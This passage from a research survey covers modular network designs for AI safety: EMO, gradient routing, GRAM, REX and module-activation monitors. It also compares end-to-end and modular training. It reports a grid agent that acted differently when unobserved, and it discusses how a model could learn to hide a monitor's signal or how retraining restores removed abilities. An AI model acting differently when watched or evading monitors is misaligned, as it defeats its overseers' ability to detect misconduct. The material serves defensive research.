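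Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two and each token uses one. In a two-token document, the router gives the first token the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second token 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.45. The averages are 0.3, 0.35, 0.075 and 0.275, so the pool is experts 1 and 2. The second token would have gone to expert 4 without the pool, but now goes to expert 2 with a rescaled probability of 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.

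Two details made this work. Developers of such models normally add a penalty for using experts unevenly. If the penalty is calculated over only a few documents, it pushes the tokens of each document towards different experts, but EMO needs them to share experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents at once, which encouraged even use across the whole set of documents. They also chose the pool size *d* at random for each document, because a model trained with one pool size did poorly when they later kept a different number of experts.

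Their main model has 14 billion weights, of which it uses 1 billion for each token. It has 128 experts, with 8 active per token. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion, and trained an ordinary mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, the two models scored as follows:

| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
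|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with generated answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the ordinary model, but it was behind on four of the five rows, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so modularity may slightly reduce capability.

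The researchers then used a few sample questions to choose the most relevant experts for each exam subject, and deleted the rest. EMO scored about 1 point lower with 25% of its experts and about 3 points lower with 12.5%. The ordinary mixture scored about 10 and 15 points lower. On MMLU, EMO's score fell from 42.8 with all 128 experts to 41.4 with 32, 39.9 with 16 and 36.1 with 8. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25. The full model scores only about 18 points above that, so a loss of 10 points is severe.

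Training with shared pools from the start worked best, but adding them late also helped. An ordinary mixture that used them only in the final phase of training scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 with 32, a loss of 3.5 points. EMO lost 1.4 points, and the ordinary mixture without shared pools lost about 10.

EMO's experts also correspond to recognisable subjects. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups had themes such as health or US politics, whereas the ordinary model's groups had themes such as proper names or definite articles. The division makes small sets of EMO's experts weaker on general questions. On both exam tests, they did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch in the miscellaneous "other" category, which the reported averages leave out.

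In one early test of separate updating, Wang and colleagues trained a set of 32 experts further in isolation, then put them back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the 32 experts had alone.

The paper also proposes uses in safety. A developer might switch off the gambling or adult-content experts in a product for children, or restrict access to the biomedical experts. A monitor might flag a mathematics answer that relies on creative-writing experts. These are suggestions for future work, and the experiments only partially support them. The experiments show that a subject's experts are nearly enough for the model to handle that subject. To show that switching off experts removes an ability, they would need to show that the model can no longer do the task without those experts and cannot easily relearn it.

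Knowledge of a subject may also remain in parts that every subject uses. One of the 128 experts is always active, and the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, are not divided into experts. Gradient routing and GRAM, two methods designed to put an ability in a removable part of a network, have to meet a harder standard, because the ability must not remain in the rest of the network after that part is removed.

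### What an overseer can infer from a map of the network

Suppose a vendor shows a bank a map of an assistant's network, with one tight cluster of units labelled "payments". If no path leads from the email to the payment output, the email cannot influence payments, and the bank can rely on this even after retraining unless the developer adds a path. A thin connection offers much less assurance, since Béna and Goodman's modules mixed their jobs with only a ninth of the possible connections between them.

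The bank needs separate evidence that the label is accurate. If the vendor chose it because the cluster is active when the assistant handles payments, the bank should ask how the assistant behaves with that cluster switched off, and how it handles payments with other clusters switched off instead. The vendor would have to repeat those tests after every update. The tests should include unusual inputs, because a second copy of the payment ability might respond only to those.

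The assistant's abilities may be separable even if a map shows no clusters, because they may lie along directions that span multiple units. But an analyst can look for those directions only if the bank names the abilities and supplies examples of each.

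## Training capabilities into removable modules

A developer who has examples of an ability can control which weights learn from those examples during training. For example, if only one small group of weights learns to forge invoices, deleting that group afterwards should remove the ability.

The simpler approach is data filtering, which leaves texts about the unwanted subject out of the training data. Filtering is hard to reverse because the network never learned the subject. But it misses any text the developer fails to label, and each training run produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to offer advanced virology knowledge to vaccine laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models.

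### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that lets labels on the training data decide where a network learns. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the usual change to each weight by a mask *m*:

*w* becomes *w* − η·*m*·∂*L*/∂*w*

The mask depends on both the weight and the example. If *m* is 1, the example updates the weight as usual. If *m* is 0, the weight does not change, but the network can still use it to make the prediction.

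To remove an ability, Cloud and colleagues add spare units to some of the network's layers. During training, examples of the ability update mainly the spare units, while other examples update the network normally. They then delete the spare units and briefly train the rest of the network on harmless text to repair any damage.

The researchers tried a similar procedure on a language model with 0.7 billion weights, using 20 words and word parts, such as "virus" and "DNA", as labels for virology. Deleting the chosen units initially raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and a short attempt to reteach virology from two examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, but only 0.03 above on web text. The virology figure was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 terms from the measurement, so the deletion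 had affected more than the model's predictions of those terms.

In another of their experiments relevant to oversight, a simulated agent moved around a small grid containing a diamond, which the researchers wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they wanted it to avoid. The researchers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. Under ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could see the result and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't.

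Gradient routing trained one expert on observed visits to the diamond and another on observed visits to the ghost, while unobserved episodes trained the whole network. The researchers then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of episodes observed, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many observed episodes. The task is tiny, and the method requires that the agent still behave sensibly after losing an expert. Cloud and colleagues say this is not true in general.

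### What selective gradient masking costs

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. This part had 64 of the 4,096 ordinary units and one of the 32 attention heads. The label on each article determined how the model used and updated its weights:

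| Article | Weights active | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology part only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology part | All except the biology part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The articles labelled as another subject train the rest of the network to work without the biology part, so that removing it later does little harm. After training, the researchers remove the biology part by setting all its weights to zero.

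They expressed the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which left out only biology articles, and a broad filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Subject | Selective masking | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|---|
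| Biology (to be removed) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The capability tax on general knowledge was therefore 5%, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. The filtered models had negative penalties because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. The masked model's general knowledge was equivalent to about 14% less computing than the narrowly filtered model's (0.95/1.10 ≈ 0.86). The larger loss was in neighbouring subjects.

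The removal was hard to undo. A model treated with RMU, a common method of unlearning after training, regained its original biology performance after further training that included 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model needed 92 million tokens, as did the broadly filtered model.

The version that removed biology best was also of little use to biologists before the removal. Its penalty on biology was 85% with the biology part still in place, probably because so few weights had learned from the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version that had a larger biology part and let biology articles update some shared weights. This lowered the penalty before removal to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after removal from 99% to 88%. A developer who wants to serve both biologists and the public has to accept weaker removal.

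### GRAM

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is a design for serving both groups. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start from an ordinary language model, in which each layer contains a small network called an MLP that processes one token at a time. They keep this as the core and add a smaller MLP beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer computes

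*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *h*ᵢₙ is the list of activations entering the layer, *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*ᵢ are the added modules. Each *m*ᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. If *E*₂ is the virology module, a vetted laboratory would get *E*₁ + *E*₂ and the public would get *E*₁ alone. Unlike a mixture of experts, GRAM has no router. Labels control the modules during training, and the developer controls them afterwards.

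When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a set probability (50% in the main test). When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes turned on so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

Letting the core learn some virology may seem to defeat the purpose, but complete isolation makes the modules weaker, because they depend on what the core knows. To measure this tradeoff, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each subject, *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α), where *s* is the number of training steps and the other letters are constants. They then find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss as the model under test:

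compute ratio = (step at which the ordinary model had this loss) / (step at which it had its own final loss)

If the GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for removed subjects.

A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone, because loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, and the last 40% of training may lower it only a little. If α were 0.1 and *s*₀ were 0, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher (0.6^(−0.1) ≈ 1.05). A ratio near 0 is unrealistic, because knowing English is enough to predict many of the words in a virology paper.

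Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories, using a model with 26 million weights and separate modules for four of the 48 story topics. They varied the probability that the core learned from those four topics. As it rose from 0 to 1, the ratio for kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. The table below compares the methods with the probability set at 0.3. The last column shows results for the removed topics after an attacker retrained the model on a small sample of them.

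| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added later (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while retraining nearly reversed the unlearning. For LoRA, the researchers trained a model only on general text, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each topic.

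The main test used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language used as a stand-in for specialised code. The model trained on 16 billion tokens of core data, made up of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each subject. The general papers were included so that learning the style of a scientific paper would not count towards a module's measured effect.

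GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text and on both kept and removed subjects. GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did when an attacker used half a million tokens from a removed subject, whereas retraining undid most of the unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the ability even from a filtered model. Filtering took five training runs to produce a model for general use and one for each subject. GRAM produced all five versions in one run, using the same amount of computing as training one ordinary model.

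LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping each subject in separate weights, which a developer can do without gradient routing. GRAM was better when several modules were on at once. With all four on, GRAM did as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, while LoRA's adapters interfered with one another. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 possible versions of the model.

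The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared versions that kept only general knowledge and virology. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, their ratios on removed subjects fell, while those for general text and virology stayed high. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, whereas large models also learn facts found only in the specialised texts.

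This trend is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues note in their blog post. Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the attacker always had half a million tokens, which was about 22% of the smallest model's virology training text and 0.2% of the largest model's. The researchers trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes. The largest did unusually well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined updates during training.

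### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active and every weight trainable. At 400 million weights, the GRAM model then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both the filtering and LoRA models. General damage does not explain the difference, because the GRAM model scored 0.96 on general text and the filtering model scored 0.99. However, the researchers had to change the sizes of the core and modules to get good results.

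They explain this by absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. Training on labelled virology texts first makes the virology module good at predicting virology. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology text, the module already predicts much of it correctly, so the core has little error to learn from.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network produces *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the core and *b* from the module. The loss is (1 − *a* − *b*)²/2, and labelled text has already raised *b* to 0.9 while *a* is still 0. Training on unlabelled text changes *a* and *b* by equal amounts until they add up to 1, which leaves *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.95. If the developer then deletes the module, the output falls to 0.05. A filtered model has no module, so the same unlabelled text would raise *a* to 1.

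Absorption requires the module to be active when the unlabelled text arrives. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in DEMix, an older design that uses only one subject module per layer at a time.

Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for absorption in much smaller models. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the weights that remained after the removal had learned as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish text also produced stronger updates in the Spanish part than in the rest of the model, even without masks. But the rest received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so the researchers think the direction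 of the updates must matter as well as their size.

Nobody has tested whether absorption explains the GRAM result, and Roland and colleagues leave that to future work. The labels in their experiment were missing at random, whereas a real classifier would more often miss texts that look unlike typical virology. Those may be the texts the module is worst at predicting.

### Moving knowledge in an existing model

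GRAM and selective gradient masking both require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that the router selects most often for hazardous text relative to general text. It copies these experts, weakens the originals and trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses light unlearning to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

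Jin and colleagues applied REX to three openly available models with up to 35 billion weights. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU's exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fourth column shows results after the developer has also trained the model further on ordinary instructions.

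| Subject and model | WMDP, original | WMDP, after REX | WMDP, after further training | MMLU, original | MMLU, after REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
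| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 74.3 | 71.9 |

REX removed most of the hazardous knowledge that these tests measure, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points when removing biology and by 1 to 2.4 points when removing cybersecurity. The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 3 points for biology on Qwen3.5, but that figure compares the treated model with and without its extra experts. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. The worst side effect was in mathematics, where removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school problems from 71.4 to 53.6, although further training raised it to 69.9.

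Deleting the copied experts from Intern-S2 lowered its biology score from 79.4 to 64.3, and the unlearning step then lowered it to 29.6. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead left the score at 78.9, so the copies did hold biology knowledge. Putting the copies back after unlearning raised the score only to 61.9, so the original experts and other shared weights must have held much of the knowledge too.

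Further training restored far less of the removed capability under REX than under ordinary unlearning. On Qwen3.5, the same training raised the biology score from 44.1 to 78.3 for a model treated with RMU, but only from 32.4 to 42.8 for the REX model. However, the REX model's developer attached the hazardous experts during this training so that they would absorb relevant updates, then deleted them again. Someone who downloads the released model would not have those experts, so the comparison does not show how well the removal would survive further training by that person.

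### Watching which modules are in use

A developer who leaves a dangerous module in place could monitor when the model uses it. Cloud and colleagues suggested this in 2024, and EMO's developers later proposed something similar for its subject experts. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) base a whole design on the idea, partly because a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

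The design begins with a general network, the "commander", which does the planning and sends each token to one or more modules, each several layers deep. Some modules specialise in subjects such as virology or cybersecurity, and a general module handles most other work. A final network, the "interpreter", turns the results into output. The commander also contains labelled experts for strategic skills such as long-term planning, deception and avoiding detection. A monitor records which modules and experts each token passes through.

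If only the virology module is in use, someone may just have asked a question about viruses. Watts and Sokol are more concerned about combinations, such as heavy use of the virology module together with those for deception and long-term planning. The monitor could then switch off the module, require permission for certain actions or alert staff.

A model can use its knowledge of virology without mentioning the subject in its written reasoning, but if that knowledge is only in one module, the model must activate the module to use it. A monitor that tracks module activations would also need little compute, because it would process a list of modules instead of pages of text.

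Monitoring which modules are active works only if the modules match their labels, and even then their activity can be hard to interpret. An email assistant that checks whether a bill is fraudulent has to think about deception, so its deception experts would be active even though it is protecting the household. Watts and Sokol expect such cases and suggest learning from experience which patterns of activity go with real misconduct. GRAM would also need changes before it could provide this signal. It has no router, so every module the developer has switched on helps process every token, and a monitor would have to measure how strongly each one responds.

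Watts and Sokol warn developers never to penalise a model during training for what this monitor detects, since that could teach the model to hide the signal. Any penalty should depend only on whether the model used the modules that match its task's label.

The proposal has no results yet, but Watts and Sokol describe five experiments that they or others could run on small models. These would test whether module use reveals an ability when the model writes no reasoning, whether removing a module removes its skill, and how much the design reduces performance. They would also test whether a skill moves elsewhere when training penalises use of its module, and whether developers can convert an existing model cheaply.

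### Abilities that do not fit in a module

The methods work best when an ability depends on knowledge that few other abilities need. Virology is a difficult case because making vaccines and making weapons require much of the same knowledge. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the points lost when the researchers removed hazardous biology. Forging invoices is harder still to isolate, because a module for it would have to contain most of the skill of writing real ones. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap this much.

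A dangerous ability can also come from combining harmless ones. Watts and Sokol give the example of general chemistry and planning, neither of which a developer would want to remove. A user might also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting a large collection of virology papers into the prompt. In reply to a reader who raised this problem, Roland and colleagues said that a company running the model on its own computers could monitor what users put in. Processing millions of tokens would also cost the user more than asking a model that already knew the subject. If the company has released the weights, nobody can monitor the prompts.

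Later training could also undo the separation. Developers normally follow the first phase of training with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Roland and colleagues do not know how either would affect GRAM. If a reward depends on solving cybersecurity problems, for example, the core may learn skills that only the module had before. The REX results cover instruction tuning on one kind of architecture. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to an 8-billion-weight model during reinforcement learning, to deal with rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour.

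The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect the added complexity to deter developers.

### Why safety behaviour should stay out of the modules

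The features that make a dangerous ability easy to remove would also make safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with fraud, easy to remove. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks et al., 2026) argues that safety behaviour is easier to lose when it depends on a few experts than when the whole network supports it. A refusal works only if the weights that produce it are active whenever a dangerous request arrives, and a router may send an unusual request to other experts. A developer who later shrinks or retrains the model may also damage those few experts without noticing, because the model would still perform ordinary tasks as well as before.

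Meng and colleagues therefore strengthen safety behaviour in shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Watts and Sokol likewise advise developers not to compartmentalise safety training. In an email assistant built this way, knowledge of how to forge an invoice would be in a removable module, while the tendency to refuse requests to forge one would be in weights that process every email.

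## What joint training gains and what it does to interfaces

GRAM may lose little performance partly because its modules are inside one network and receive its full activations. A developer who wants people to be able to read what passes between modules has to narrow that channel, which tends to reduce performance more. Joint training can recover some of the lost performance, but it can also change what the messages mean.

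### Why parts trained together tend to do better

Joint training fits every part to the final goal. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) counts this among the method's merits, although it criticises the method. Suppose the email assistant's developer trains the reader separately, on the average accuracy of the form's four fields. Reader A gets 1% of entries wrong in every field. Reader B gets 4% of due dates wrong, always by one day, but only 0.2% of payees, amounts and invoice numbers. Separate training favours Reader A, which has the lower average error rate (1% against 1.15%). But if a one-day error in the due date is harmless, about 3% of Reader A's forms contain a harmful error, compared with 0.6% of Reader B's, so training on the final payment would favour Reader B.

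A fixed message format also discards information. Suppose the reader turns an email *E* into a form *F*, the planner sees only *F*, and *Y* is the correct payment. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory,

*I*(*F*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *Y*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, processing the email cannot add information about the right payment, and it may lose some. If a smudged bill is for either €100 or €700, and the reader thinks €100 slightly more likely, the form has room only for €100. The planner may know that this supplier always charges about €700, but nothing on the form shows that €700 was possible. A jointly trained reader could pass on both possibilities. The inequality only limits what information is available, though, and a network that receives the whole email may still fail to use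 it.

Errors also accumulate across stages. An assistant with four stages, each right 95% of the time, is right only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time if the errors are independent and later stages don't correct them. For the assistant to reach 95%, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time. If each stage were still right 95% of the time but later stages corrected half the errors from each of the first three, the assistant would be right 0.975³ × 0.95 ≈ 88% of the time.

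Joint training encourages such corrections because the planner can learn that the reader often mistakes a 1 for a 7. But a developer can get some of this benefit without joint training by finishing the reader first and then training the planner on the forms the reader actually produces instead of error-free ones.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the general case against building human ideas into AI systems. It reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers made early progress by building in their own understanding of the problem. Search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, later outperformed those systems. Sutton concludes that designs based on "how we think we think" eventually perform worse than these general methods.

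Dividing an assistant into a reader, a planner and a payer builds in an idea of this kind, because it copies how a person might do the job. However, Sutton's examples are about performance, not safety, and they don't show that all built-in structure is harmful. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a fixed wiring pattern that applies the same small filter across an image.

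### When a divided task needs less data

Joint training doesn't need labels for the intermediate steps, but it may need far more examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue this for systems that must almost never fail, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology. To confirm that an undivided system fails on no more than a share ε of inputs, a tester needs at least about 1/ε examples. With far fewer, the tester will probably see no failures, whether or not the system is good enough.

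Now suppose a car hits another vehicle only if three detectors all miss it. If each detector misses one vehicle in a million, and the misses are nearly independent, the chance that all three miss is at most

*c*³ × (10⁻⁶)³

where *c* allows for slight dependence. With *c* = 1.1, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The paper also gives a formula for what a test without failures can establish. After a million such examples, a tester can be 95% confident that an undivided system fails less than about 12 times in a million. If each of three detectors passes a million examples, the same formula puts the chance of a joint miss below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

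Common-mode failures would undermine this result. If thick fog caused 1% of each detector's misses and affected all three at once, they would all miss one vehicle in 100 million, billions of times the rate calculated above. No feasible test could confirm a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ directly, so the figure depends on the argument that the detectors fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the whole system almost never fails while all its modules work. The Tempe crash makes that hard to accept, because the one-second wait before braking was part of the design.

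Newer theory finds a smaller advantage from labelled intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers models that apply one learned step repeatedly, and assumes a limit on how flexible that step can be. The number of training examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if the data show every step, but it can grow in proportion to the number of steps if the data show only final answers. Final answers can also be easier to learn than the steps themselves. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which a single step is hard to learn, but two steps in a row give the same result whichever version of the step is correct, so learning the final answer takes no data.

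Joint training can also fail to find a solution the network could represent. Glasmachers stacked small modules that each copied one of ten symbols through a bottleneck of four units. Each added module made training take roughly ten times as long, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to learn how its world worked and plan five moves ahead. Training the world model and the planner together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs, although each could learn without trouble when trained alone. These are toy problems, as Glasmachers acknowledges, and developers now routinely train much deeper networks end to end.

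Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks made up of 2 to 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. Training data was unlimited, and each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules. Networks in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment beat undivided ones only slightly. They left some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, undivided networks often did as well or better.

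*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) predicts a much larger benefit. As the input varies in more independent ways, an undivided network needs exponentially more training examples, while a suitable modular network does not need more. The theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights and assumes that the task is a sum of subtasks, each depending on only a few features of the input.

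In the paper's experiments, the amount of data needed still grew with the number of dimensions. On one task, an ordinary modular network did worse than an undivided one. Boopathy and colleagues got better results by first searching for the inputs each module should use, then training all the modules together.

In these experiments, a correct division of the task helped, but end-to-end training often failed to find it. The researchers knew the correct division because they had built the tasks from separate parts. Sutton doubts that people can supply a correct division for tasks they did not design, such as understanding language.

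### Speech translation

Speech translation provides a comparison on a real task. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text translator translates it, while a direct model goes from sound to translated text. The transcript is an interface that anyone who knows the language can read, but it can leave out tone of voice. For example, a rising tone can turn "you paid the bill" into a question, but if the recogniser omits the question mark, the translator may not be able to tell that it was one.

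Direct models do not consistently outperform cascades, which suggests that information loss and accumulated errors are not the main influences on performance. Early studies found direct models as good as cascades or better, but *Hearing to Translate* (2025) describes the recent evidence as more mixed, with direct models still struggling in realistic tests with many languages or little data. In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), a new direct model translated English into German better than an existing direct model, SeamlessM4T, but worse than a cascade of the Whisper recogniser and the NLLB translator. The paper also notes that every entry in the offline track of IWSLT 2024, an annual speech translation competition, was a cascade. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) treats a cascade's score as the upper limit for its direct model, which approached that limit on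 translation after training only on speech recognition.

One reason is that recordings with translations are scarce, whereas a cascade's two parts can learn separately from transcribed speech and translated text. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) compared the two approaches within a single kind of model, which either wrote a transcript before translating or translated directly. Transcribing first had done better in earlier work, but direct translation improved more steadily as the researchers added examples. They produced those examples with a translation pipeline, so the direct approach may overtake the modular one partly by training on its output.

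Some direct models may also behave like cascades internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared four speech models with five cascades on six tasks, pairing the recogniser with the same language model that the speech model used. It found that some designs were closer to a cascade than others. A direct model that behaves like a cascade gains little from processing the audio directly, and its users have no separate transcript to check.

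In translation, using a readable interface has so far reduced accuracy little or not at all. Text is an unusually good interface because it already expresses most of what a translator needs and people have produced so much of it. Few other tasks have an intermediate format with both advantages. Direct translation models may also become more accurate than those that use text as an interface as their training data grow.

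### Concepts that stop meaning what they say

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies networks built around a readable interface. A concept predictor takes an image and estimates features that experts have chosen, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. An answer predictor receives only those estimates and predicts the result, such as arthritis severity. A doctor can read and correct the estimates.

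The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the answer predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, they finish the concept predictor first, and the answer predictor learns from its estimates. In joint training, both parts learn together by reducing

*L*(answer) + λ·*L*(concepts)

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts matters. The X-ray models used ten concepts. The bird models used 112, such as wing colour, to distinguish 200 species.

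| Training | X-ray error (grades from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not worsen performance on X-rays, and a sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard one. On birds, using concepts lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with independent training, and joint training recovered about 4 of those points. The concepts also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. When the researchers changed the backgrounds that went with each species, the standard model misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint and independent models.

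Correcting the two most useful X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error. But in a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

Suppose, for example, that the email assistant's form has one field, the probability that the payee is known, and the developer trains the reader and planner together. The assistant should pay only if the payee is known and the email sets no condition, such as waiting for a boiler to arrive. The four kinds of email below are equally common, and the planner pays whenever the number in the field is above 0.9.

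| Payee known | Email sets a condition | Number sent | Rounded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.02 | No | Hold |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | No | Hold |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Yes | Hold |
| Yes | No | 0.99 | Yes | Pay |

The field is always correct when its values are rounded. But the planner can also use the difference between 0.80 and 0.99 to learn about the condition, which has no field on the form. If the planner received only a true yes or no, it would have to guess whenever the payee is known, and would be right 75% of the time overall. With the hidden signal, it is always right. Sending 0.80 instead of 0.99 slightly raises the concept loss, but unless λ is large, the better payment decisions reduce the total loss. If a householder then confirms that the payee is known and changes 0.80 to 1, the planner pays before the boiler arrives.

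Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it by how much more the estimated concept *ĉ* reveals about the answer *y* than the true concept *c* does:

leakage = [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)

or zero if this is negative. *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the email example, *H*(*y*) is 0.81 bits. The true field would supply 0.31 of these and the number sent supplies all 0.81, so the score is about 0.62.

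### How much real models leak

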